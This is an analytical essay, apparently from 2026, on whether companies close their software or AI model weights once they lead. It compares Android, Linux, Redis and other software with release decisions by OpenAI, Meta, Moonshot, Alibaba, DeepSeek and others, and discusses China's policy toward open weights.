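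Users can still install an app from an unverified developer, but they have to turn on a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, 2026). The campaign group Keep Android Open is wrong to say that there is "no opt-out," but its basic complaint is fair, because developers who want to avoid Google altogether now face an obstacle that Google controls. In a readers' poll cited by Keverenge in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026), 82% called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, though people who follow Android news are not typical phone users.

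Android's lead doesn't explain the timing of these changes very well, because Android had been the most popular phone system for well over a decade by 2025. Both of Google's stated reasons are also plausible. But the lead probably made the changes easier to impose. In 2009 a manufacturer that disliked Google's terms could have turned to Microsoft or Symbian. By 2018 Android had more than 95% of the market for licensable phone systems outside China, so manufacturers had almost no alternative.

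Several parts of Android have stayed open. Google still publishes the core system under a license that allows forks, so Amazon can still build Fire OS and hobbyists can still make their own versions for old phones. Google sometimes publishes the source late. In 2011 it held back a tablet version for months, saying it would release the source "when it is ready." Google also has to publish its changes to the kernel, the innermost part of the system, because the kernel comes from Linux, whose license requires it. It still develops Jetpack, a set of tools for app developers, in public.

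### Other cases that test the pattern

Android might be unusual, since few companies have a business as profitable as search to protect. Other cases help show whether success leads companies to close their software, and what might stop them. Some of the companies below never took the lead, and others could not close the software they had supported.

| Software | Position at release | Complement | Later history |
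|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape's browser (1998) | Ahead, but losing share quickly | Server software and a website | Netscape lost; a nonprofit turned the code into Firefox |
| Linux, with IBM's backing (from about 2000) | IBM behind Sun and Microsoft in server operating systems | Servers, consulting and business software | Linux won; IBM bought its main commercial supplier |
| Google's Kubernetes (2014) | Far behind Amazon in cloud computing | Cloud computing | Kubernetes won; Google still trails in cloud |
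| Elasticsearch, Redis and HashiCorp's Terraform (2009–2014) | Newcomers | Support, paid features and hosting | All three became popular; their owners dropped open licenses |

Netscape was still the leader when it announced that it would publish its browser code, but pressure from Microsoft had cut its share to about 60%, according to CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* (1998). Browser sales had fallen from about 45% of its revenue to 13% in a year, according to the company's announcement, reprinted in *Anyone remember this?* (2008). Netscape had little browser income left to lose, and it hoped that a free browser would sell more of its server software. Given these figures, the decision looks more calculated than in Spolsky's account, where the managers mostly went along with their programmers. The case also suggests that a leader may behave like a follower when it expects to lose.

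The plan failed. AOL agreed to buy Netscape before the end of the year, and within about five years Microsoft had more than 90% of the market. Since Netscape never regained the lead, we can't know whether it would have closed its code again. Google's Chrome is a better test. Google published most of Chrome's code in 2008, when Microsoft led, and still publishes it now that Chrome is the most widely used browser. But in 2021 it cut off other browsers built on that code from its service for syncing bookmarks and passwords. As with Android, Google kept the base open and restricted a service on top of it.

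In 2000 IBM promised to spend a billion dollars on Linux the next year. A good free operating system made its servers and consulting more attractive, and took business from Sun and Microsoft. But IBM didn't own Linux and couldn't have closed it after it won. Thousands of people had written parts of it under a license that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source with the recipients. In 2019 IBM bought Red Hat, the leading seller of Linux to businesses, for $34 billion. Four years later Red Hat stopped posting the exact source of its main product publicly and gave it only to customers, with contract terms that discourage them from passing it on. The license allowed little more restriction than that, and Red Hat still publishes the code of a closely related version.

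Google also gave up control of Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many computers. Kubernetes made it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, which helped Google as it tried to win them from Amazon. Google handed the project to an independent foundation in 2015, so rivals could rely on it without worrying that Google would take it back. By 2018 Amazon was selling a Kubernetes service too. Google remains behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, so this case supports the claim that companies open software to catch up, but it doesn't show what Google would do as the leader. Google kept control of a related project, Istio, until 2022, when it gave it to the same foundation after complaints from IBM, which had helped create it.

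Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp fit the reversal claim best. Their products began as free software from newcomers and became standard tools for searching data, storing it for quick access and setting up cloud servers. The companies then replaced their open licenses, Elastic in 2021, HashiCorp in 2023 and Redis in 2024. Most people could still read and use the code, but rivals could no longer sell it as a competing service.

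Competitors' use of the code also helps explain why they did it. Amazon and other cloud companies had been selling hosted versions of Elasticsearch and Redis, and HashiCorp complained that competitors used its code without contributing. Outsiders were taking the complementary income that, under the release rule, had made openness worthwhile. Google has mostly avoided this problem because competitors can copy Android's code but not Google's search business or the Play Store.

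The license changes also led to forks. Amazon continued Elasticsearch as OpenSearch, and opponents of HashiCorp's change continued Terraform as OpenTofu. Valkey, a fork of Redis backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle, appeared about a week after Redis announced its change. Elastic brought back an open license as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. This license is stricter than their original ones because it requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish the modifications. The forks probably made staying closed less valuable. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, explained the return differently, saying that the earlier change had worked because Amazon was now committed to its own version.

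HashiCorp did not return to its old license, and neither did IBM after buying the company in 2025. Under the new license, each version becomes open source four years after its release. This is a form of delayed release, though four years would be a very long time for an AI model.

These cases suggest that successful owners close what they make money from and leave the rest open. This partly supports the reversal claim, mainly for AI companies that depend on selling access to their models.

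### Released weights are easier to keep and harder to continue

Long after a phone is sold, it needs security fixes from its software supplier, and its apps need an up-to-date app store and services. Google can therefore change what people can do with phones they already own. The new verification rules apply to devices running Android 7, which came out in 2016. The developer of an open-weight model can't add an identity check or a 24-hour wait to copies that people have already downloaded.

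Google also has leverage over Android that developers of open-weight models mostly lack over their models. An Android fork without the Play Store is missing most of what customers want, whereas an open-weight model can write code or answer questions without anything else from its developer. A developer could try to copy Google by keeping its best tools closed and making them work only with its own models. This would probably give it less control than Google has over phones, because customers can often switch models fairly easily and other companies can build their own tools.

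Yet an AI developer has more control over what comes next than a software company does. When Redis changed its license, programmers could keep improving the last open version because they had the source code and knew how to work on it. People who have only a model's weights can adapt it, but a successor that keeps up with the frontier would usually take a new training run, with far more computing power than most of them have. An abandoned model therefore falls behind much faster than abandoned software does.

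Closing is also simpler for an AI developer. Elastic had to change a license that people relied on, and Google had to write contracts that courts later examined. An AI company only has to withhold the weights of its next model. This breaks no license and requires no announcement, so outsiders may take a while to notice. Its users' best protection is another developer that keeps publishing models of similar quality, since a fork of last year's model would help them much less.

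Governments face the same difference in timing. Ten years after Android's launch, the European Commission ordered Google to change its contracts, and the order still affected new phones. Nobody can undo a release of weights, so a limit has to apply before release, when the developer's decision to publish or withhold them also matters most.

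## What AI companies did when their position changed

An AI company decides whether to publish the weights of each new model, so its past decisions are some evidence of what it would do if its position changed. The records of seven companies only partly support the position explanation. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models while it was ahead, as the explanation predicts. But Meta and Alibaba stopped while they were behind, and both later reversed that decision. Moonshot rose to second place on a major index and still published. Since 2019, none of the seven has published its best language model while leading the world, so the most useful test is still missing.

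### OpenAI closed while it was ahead

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory near the front of its field, announced a language model called GPT-2. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next few months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then outsiders had built similar models, so withholding GPT-2 would have done very little to prevent misuse.

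GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and had no free equivalent when OpenAI launched it in June 2020. OpenAI sold access to it and never published the weights. It said that sales would help pay for its research, that few people could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused a hosted one. It didn't mention being ahead, but the first reason depended on its lead, since customers wouldn't have paid much for GPT-3 if they could have downloaded something just as good. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping even the model's size secret.

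In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all of his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Altman said that the spread of Chinese open models had been one factor in the decision. OpenAI was still at or near the front overall, but after more than five years without publishing an open language model, it was far behind in open weights. The release fits the position explanation if we treat overall capability and open weights as two separate races.

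OpenAI didn't update gpt-oss quickly enough to win over everyone who wanted an open model. When the American coding company Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as a base for its own model in 2026, gpt-oss was eight months old and Kimi was eight weeks old, according to the investor Tunguz.

OpenAI is the best example of a leader closing its models, but its history doesn't show whether the lead was the cause. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI also set up a for-profit arm, took a billion dollars from Microsoft and began training much more expensive models. It would have needed revenue even if another company had been slightly ahead.

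### Meta closed while it was behind

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued publicly for open source in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. The largest version came close to the best closed models. Zuckerberg said Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them would not hurt Meta the way it would hurt OpenAI. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. Both reasons would have applied equally if Meta had been in the lead.

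Llama then lost ground, with a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta spent billions of dollars on a new AI team, and on April 8, 2026 it released the team's first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include open models.

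Meta had not taken the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that three months later the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding benchmark. Position could still explain the decision if Meta moved to a closed model because it *expected* to lead, having just paid for a much stronger team, but Meta didn't give this reason, and its later releases make it less convincing.

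In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). This was an ordinary case of partial closing. On October 15 Meta published the much larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. This was the previously closed Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Version 1.1 came out in July, so Meta kept 1.2 closed for little more than three months at most.

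Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gave wide access as the reason for the release, including the freedom to run an advanced model at home. Running it at home requires two top-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Meta had given the model extra safety training, and it met the release thresholds of the company's own risk framework. The license is free for "many developers" but limits commercial use. Chen (2026) called the release a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

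Meta trailed the best American models both when it kept Muse Spark's weights closed and when it released the weights of version 1.2 six months later, so its rank can't explain both decisions. It may have kept Muse Spark closed to make money, since it had just made a very large investment and now had a service through which developers could pay for its models. It may have opened version 1.2 because exclusive access to a model that wasn't the best turned out to be worth little, though Meta hasn't said so.

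### Moonshot kept publishing as it rose

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, once argued that whether a company open-sources its models depends on its position. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes an interview from March 2024, when Moonshot had only a closed model. Yang said that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it "would very likely be irrational." He thought companies that were behind might do it, or might release a small model to stir things up, because their models had no value if kept closed. He also expected closed models to stay ahead, since they attract talent and capital.

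Moonshot soon behaved like the laggards Yang had described. Its first model attracted so few users that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the blog Interconnected. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. A month later Yang told an interviewer that openness was a mix of belief and market tactic. He said publishing didn't improve the base model but did bring in customers. A start-up could, for instance, train K2 to do legal work and give it custom tools. In March 2026 Yang told a forum in Beijing that open models were becoming the new standard and that hardware makers often had to prove their products' performance on them, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026).

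Moonshot's rank changed a great deal over this period. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its general index, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 58. The best models from OpenAI and Google had 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot published the weights twelve days after the launch.

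This is the closest anyone has come to testing Yang's prediction, but it isn't quite a counterexample because Moonshot had no lead to protect. Customers who wanted the best model could still buy it from Anthropic. Moonshot also had little power over prices. It charged $10 per million output tokens (pieces of words), half the price of Opus 5.5, even though it had charged $15 for the weaker K3 in July. Under the release rule, a company in second place will still publish its weights. The case does count against the idea that companies stop publishing as soon as they get near the front.

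Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models could do. In the company's own test, models tried to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts undid only a small part of the improvement.

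Danger seems to explain this decision better than rank does. But Moonshot judged danger by comparison with other free models, and by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. A developer that uses this standard can justify publishing a more dangerous model whenever another developer has published one.

### Alibaba and Z.ai closed some models, then published again

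Alibaba began publishing its Qwen models in August 2023. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, gave some of the reasons at a conference in January 2026, in remarks translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Alibaba had made a very small model for its own experiments, and a junior colleague wanted to release it so that students without much computing power could finish their degrees on time. Lin thought the model was almost useless but agreed. Phone makers then asked for a slightly larger one.

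Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has given a more commercial reason, which is that free models bring business to its cloud. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, who credit much of this to developers using Qwen on its machines. (Growth at that rate during an AI boom doesn't tell us how much came from giving the models away.)

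In spring 2026 Alibaba offered two new models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Qwen 3.5 Omni, only through its own cloud. Qwen 3.7 was also closed. On July 19, however, Alibaba said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. By late August it was seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

Alibaba was behind the American frontier the whole time, so a change of rank can't explain either decision. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* attributed the return to openness to Xi Jinping's praise of it in a speech that month. Competition from Moonshot may also explain it. Moonshot had unveiled K3 only days before Alibaba's promise and had said it would publish the weights. With a strong free model on the way, Alibaba had less to gain from keeping its own closed. The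 timing fits both explanations, and both may be right.

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, made a similar turn. It released GLM-4.5 openly in July 2025, when, according to its founder, Tang Jie, it was briefly ahead of its Chinese rivals. In January 2026 Tang warned that China's gap with the United States might be widening, because people were comparing Chinese models only with the American models they could see. Within a few months Z.ai had announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo. The position explanation would hardly predict this, since Tang thought China might be falling further behind.

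That summer Z.ai published again, with GLM-5.2. According to The Strategist, it also won attention by releasing a large open model the day after Anthropic cut off international access to Claude Fable 5. Foreign customers who had just lost a closed model had reason to want one that nobody could take away. Tang had argued in 2025 that China's AI industry should use open and closed models as "two legs," and Z.ai's record looks more like that approach than a policy that changes with its rank.

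### The companies that changed least

DeepSeek has the steadiest record of the seven. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that closed models offer only temporary protection, because even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned respect. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, V4 in spring 2026 and V4.1-Flash later that year. Its policy didn't visibly change in that time, although it went from little known abroad to the most famous Chinese laboratory before Moonshot passed it.

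This is better evidence of conviction than any statement by a founder, but DeepSeek has never been far enough ahead to lose much by being open. It also seems to depend less on sales than its rivals. The hedge fund High-Flyer backs it, and in July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, compared with $15 for Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026). Liang's argument that keeping models closed gives only temporary protection is also easier for a follower to believe, since a company with a two-year lead might find temporary protection worthwhile.

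ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes some of its models but keeps its best image and video generators closed. Its Seedance 2.0 competes with the best video models in the world, as does Kling 3.0, a closed model from another Chinese company, Kuaishou. These two models are the best Chinese evidence for the reversal claim because Chinese companies are at or near the front in video generation.

But a company that was always closed hasn't reversed anything, and I would need to see an open flagship followed by a closed one.

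ByteDance also runs some of the world's largest video apps, which can use such a model directly, and realistic fake video carries legal risks whether or not the developer is ahead. Two other big Chinese companies, Tencent and Baidu, keep their main language models closed without being in the lead, although Baidu has published older generations, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*.

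### Paying for the next model

Chinese laboratories released closed models in spring 2026 because they needed money, according to ChinaTalk. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Beijing praised open source in policy documents but had barely begun to fund the laboratories. Small open models could attract foreign customers, but the revenue wouldn't cover the cost of the enormous data centers that the next generation of models required.

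Moonshot's finances illustrate the pressure. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that the company's annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and usage projected over a year) passed $100 million in March 2026. It passed $200 million by about May. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of around $200 million for training a single frontier open-weight model. A year's revenue at the May rate would pay for roughly one training run, with nothing left for salaries or the computers that serve customers.

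The need for revenue explains the closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai better than rank does, because rising costs affect followers as much as leaders. It doesn't explain why both companies soon released open weights again, when their costs had presumably not fallen. They may have done so partly because a closed model brings in money only if people want to buy it. ChinaTalk conceded that it's easier to create a buzz with an open model than with a closed one that nobody will pay for. Publicity can also attract investment. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of more than $20 billion, after a year of open releases.

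### Too few chips to serve everyone

Moonshot has often had more customers than its machines could handle. After it released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, capacity became so tight that some businesses offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars to get priority. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3.

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that this kind of shortage is at most a secondary reason for Chinese openness. They accept that training takes a fixed number of chips for some weeks or months, whereas serving customers takes more chips with every new user, and that Chinese companies can't match American companies' supply. But they point to reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud companies, and to older chips that can run finished models well enough.

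They also argue that a shortage of chips is not the main reason companies publish their models, because they see laboratories with many chips publishing and those with few trying to sell access. Alibaba has China's largest cloud and has published more than anyone, while several smaller companies tried to keep their models closed until competition forced them to open up. Meta also published its models, although it had huge computing resources and faced no export controls.

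Alibaba's conduct in 2026 fits this argument less well. When Kotasthane and colleagues published it in August, Alibaba had been withholding its top models since the spring, Meta had closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot, which was short of chips, had just released K3 with open weights. That is close to the pattern they said a shortage would produce. Alibaba's promise to open Qwen 3.8 supports their argument, and so does Z.ai's closed GLM-5-Turbo, since Z.ai is a much smaller company. But Alibaba changed its policy twice within a few months, and its stock of chips can't have changed enough to explain that.

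The argument from idle capacity is also weaker than it looks. Moonshot can't use spare chips in another company's data center unless it rents them, but if it publishes its weights, the owner can run the model on those chips at its own expense. And not every company had capacity to spare, since Lin said in January that serving customers took up the vast majority of Alibaba's computing power too. Shortage is probably one reason for Moonshot's openness, but it can't explain the openness of Chinese companies in general.

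### Charging the companies that host the model

Until K3, a cloud company could download a Kimi model, sell access to it and keep all the revenue. Under K2's license, very large businesses only had to display the model's name. K3's license is stricter, as Willison (2026) showed by comparing the two in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Companies that sell access to models and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $20 million over any twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud company that resells models is over that threshold, according to Interconnected, while most businesses can still run K3 for their own purposes without paying.

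In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on how to split the revenue or how to check how much customers used the model. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

A revenue share also makes it harder for hosts to undercut the developer's prices. Suppose a host spends $7 on computing to produce some text. It can sell the text for just over $7 if it owes the developer nothing, but if it owes 30% of its revenue, it has to charge at least $10 to break even. The developer then gets $3 from a customer it may not have had the chips to serve. Moonshot's terms may already have had this effect. When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter,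 and most charged the same price as Moonshot.

Charging hosts changes the release rule, because a developer that publishes its model no longer gives up all the income from its lead. A company that could charge hosts might therefore keep publishing for longer after it moved ahead. The arrangement works best for models as large as K3, which most customers have to use through a host that Moonshot can charge. With a smaller model, more customers would run their own copies and pay nothing.

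Requiring a contract with Moonshot also makes the model easier for governments to control. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has questioned whether American courts would let the government stop companies from downloading and using open weights, which may count as information. A contract is more clearly a business transaction, so Washington could block it under existing rules or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. Moonshot is gaining revenue partly by giving up some of the independence from governments that made open weights attractive.

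### What the researchers wanted

Staff at the same company sometimes disagree about openness. According to The Strategist, Moonshot's technical staff told a visitor in May 2026 that the research team preferred open models because of what they could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. K3's license looks like a compromise between the two. Altman's remark about his colleagues suggests a similar disagreement at OpenAI.

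These convictions probably affect decisions that are close on commercial grounds, and they may help companies recruit. It's much harder to say whether they would last if a company gained a large lead. Researchers at a trailing company can favor openness without much commercial sacrifice, but the sacrifice would grow as the company moved ahead.

### Which cases fit

The table counts a decision as fitting the position explanation if a trailing company published one of its leading models or a company at the front withheld its best one. In most of the decisions that fit, a trailing company published a model, which the other explanations predict equally well. Only OpenAI and ByteDance provide much support for the reversal claim, though ByteDance's video models were never open.

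| Decision | Position at the time | Does it fit? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes all of GPT-2 (November 2019) | Near the front | No | Little sign of misuse; similar models existed |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3 (June 2020) | Ahead | Yes | Danger and the need for revenue |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (August 2025) | At or near the front overall, behind in open weights | Yes, as partial closing | Concern about reliance on Chinese models |
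| Meta withholds Muse Spark (April 2026) | Behind | No | Return on a large investment |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2 (October 2026) | Behind | Yes | Profit from its other businesses |
| Moonshot publishes K2 and K3 (2025–2026) | Behind | Yes | Shortage of chips |
| Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Second on one index at launch | Yes, but close to the limit | Shortage of chips; income from hosts |
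| Alibaba withholds Qwen 3.6 Plus and 3.7 (2026) | Behind | No | Need for revenue |
| Alibaba promises to open Qwen 3.8 (July 2026) | Behind | Yes | Political pressure |
| Z.ai withholds GLM-5-Turbo (spring 2026) | Behind | No | Need for revenue |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 (summer 2026) | Behind | Yes | Publicity |
| DeepSeek publishes R1 and V4 (2025–2026) | Behind, by varying amounts | Yes | Conviction |
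| ByteDance withholds Seedance 2.0 (by April 2026) | At or near the front in video | Yes | Use in its own apps; legal risk |

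## Why China supports open weights, and what might make it restrict them

China's AI companies seem to have made most of their release decisions themselves, but the government could have overruled any of them. It has legal and informal ways to stop a company from publishing weights, as Webster pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably thought the risks were acceptable. Beijing benefits from open models in several ways, only some of which depend on China being behind.

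### What "open source and openness" means

The phrase "open source and openness" (*kaiyuan kaifang*) goes back to China's 2017 plan for AI. The plan's drafters meant sharing software and research in general. They can't have had today's language models in mind, because Google researchers had published the paper that led to those models only a few days earlier, as Webster notes. State media later used the phrase for cloud computing and data sets, according to The Strategist, and in March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip designs.

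China supported open source partly to rely less on foreign software. Google and Facebook had published free tools for building AI, and according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), Chinese companies started similar projects, such as Baidu's Apollo for self-driving cars. In 2021, the 14th Five-Year Plan prioritized getting institutions to publish their code, on the grounds that this sped up science and technology. The emphasis on openness continued in a national program to spread AI through the economy, launched in August 2025, and in the draft of the next five-year plan. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI.

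China was behind in software when this policy began, which fits the claim that followers favor openness because they are behind. But the policy has hardly changed in nine years, even as Chinese companies have come within months of the American frontier, so small changes in rank don't seem to affect the policy much.

"We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," Xi Jinping said on July 17, 2026, in his first in-person appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The line was part of the first of his four points about international AI. The Wall Street Journal, among others, took it as an endorsement of open-weight models, but Xi's second point was about security and control, and he also asked for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster connects this to a formula that gives development and security equal weight, which Xi has used since 2014 and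 China's rules on generative AI repeat. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

Xi's phrase "open source and openness" doesn't commit China to much if taken literally. He didn't mention weights, frontier models or how soon after launch a company should publish. Chinese uses one term for both open-source and open-weight AI. China could publish data sets, programming tools and older models, keep its best weights private, and still claim to be encouraging openness. According to The Strategist, the term is vague enough for Beijing to drop open models altogether if it needs to.

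Chinese developers may also have taken Xi's Shanghai speech as a message to them. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among the newsletter's staff, Lily Ottinger thought Xi was reassuring developers who feared a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. Aqib Zakaria thought he was telling companies not to close their models. Jordan Schneider was reminded of Xi's 2017 speech in Davos, which presented China as open for business shortly before it put economic pressure on South Korea. Xi ended the Shanghai speech with a line about how the wise adapt to changing circumstances, taken from a record of debates around 81 BC on how the state should govern the salt and iron industries.

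The chair of the conference's high-level meeting on AI governance also issued a statement calling an open-source ecosystem "an important path to the inclusive development of AI," but adding that governments should respect companies' independent choices on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist took this to mean that a company may close its models if it would otherwise go bankrupt, which is consistent with Beijing's tolerance of closed models from Alibaba and ByteDance. The call to respect companies' choices would be less useful to a company that wanted to publish a model the government considered dangerous.

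### What the state gets from open models

The Chinese government didn't start the wave of open models. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think officials saw how well the world received it and decided to encourage similar work. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says government support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models, but was not the only factor, and warns that the support may not last.

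The first benefit to China was prestige. R1's release took roughly a trillion dollars off the value of technology stocks and showed that China was not as far behind as most people had thought, probably including many Chinese officials. This was hard to dismiss because the weights were public, so outsiders could test the model themselves.

Open models also help China's diplomacy. In his Shanghai speech, Xi promised to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international AI organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that such offers would have little appeal if nobody wanted Chinese models. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications. China gives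 away the weights, sells the products around them, and gains customers who depend on it.

The weights alone create little dependence, since a ministry that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing does. Most of the dependence would have to come from hosting, updates and technical help. Cost is another limit. Irene Zhang, also of ChinaTalk, pointed out that Kimi K3 was more expensive than earlier Chinese open models, which matters most in the poorer countries China is trying to win over.

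Free models also reduce what American companies can charge. Webster suggests that this may appeal to leaders who want to hit back at US chip controls, and Kotasthane and colleagues think it could also help China catch up. But in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), Schneider saw no coordinated national strategy to drive down the price of AI, though he thought one might be emerging. The government could afford such a strategy, which Schneider estimated would cost much less than China has already spent on promoting cars, solar panels and semiconductors.

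Finally, China sells much of what people need to use AI. Its cloud companies can host the models, and its chip makers are trying to win developers away from the software that ties them to Nvidia. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open weights can help the chip makers do this, and that outside developers who improve Chinese models partly make up for the hardware China can't buy.

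Kotasthane and colleagues extend this argument to energy, since China controls more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. This is less convincing because a data center running Claude needs electricity too. Free Chinese models therefore help Chinese solar companies only by increasing total AI use.

### The two feedback loops

Luong's March 2026 paper gives the most detailed account of how openness might strengthen Chinese industry. Luong is a staff analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes one feedback loop in software and another in factories.

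The digital loop begins when a laboratory publishes a model. Other developers download and adapt it, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Some are competing laboratories, which can build on each other's work. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen to reason like its own R1, and said the result could outperform one of OpenAI's smaller models. Others make specialized versions for customers who had no use for the original. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had built from a Qwen model. Popular models bring their developers talent, investment and customers, which help to pay for the next model.

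At least the first part of this appears to be happening. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. By the end of that year, developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

The physical loop runs through workplaces:

1. A factory takes a free model and trains it further for a narrow job, such as spotting defective parts.
2. Using the model produces data about real machines and products, which nobody could collect from the internet.
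3. The factory uses the data to improve the model.
4. The better model can do more jobs, which produce more data.

Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong that uses high-definition cameras to inspect its products. It cut its repair rate by 20% and saved just over a million yuan a year, or about $140,000.

Small models connect the loops because open-source developers produce them in large numbers and factories can run them on modest hardware. Luong concludes that American limits on advanced chips may slow the training of China's largest models but do little to slow the physical loop.

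There is much less evidence for the physical loop than for the digital one, and it consists mostly of China's manufacturing capacity and a few examples with modest savings. Data from one factory doesn't automatically help anyone else. Luong acknowledges that China's data security law restricts sharing, and quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai describing the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered." Even in the digital loop, a download may not improve the original developer's model, as Moonshot's founder said of K2.

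The paper's introduction leaves open whether China prefers openness or adopted it because of a shortage of chips. Its conclusion, as Kotasthane and colleagues quote it, more firmly calls the strategy "a coherent doctrine." Both explanations could be true. China could have started publishing models because it lacked chips, then found that this suited its industries, in which case it might continue after the shortage ended.

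### Which gains would survive a Chinese lead

If China had the world's best model, it would need open weights less for prestige, because people would admire the model even if they had to pay for it. Like any follower that has overtaken its rival, it would also have less reason to try to reduce American companies' income.

If China led in AI, it would still want influence in developing countries, but it would have other ways to get it. It could offer its best models to friendly governments as a service and cut off unfriendly ones, which it couldn't do with published weights.

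Demand for Chinese cloud services, chips and equipment is the gain most likely to last. The Chinese state is more like Google than Stability AI in this respect, because it benefits from many industries that cheap AI could help, whereas a laboratory such as Moonshot has little to sell apart from its model. If China took the lead, the government might therefore want open releases to continue for longer than the laboratories did. It could pay the laboratories to keep releasing weights, and it already has a small stake in DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk, state funds took part in a DeepSeek fundraising round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), although Liang Wenfeng put in 20 billion yuan of his own to keep control.

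The digital loop would continue too, though foreign rivals would then be learning from the best model available. The physical loop doesn't depend on foreign users. Chinese factories need cheap models they can adapt, which can be small and some way behind the frontier. Beijing could therefore keep its strongest models private and still get most of the benefits Luong describes.

### Moves toward restriction

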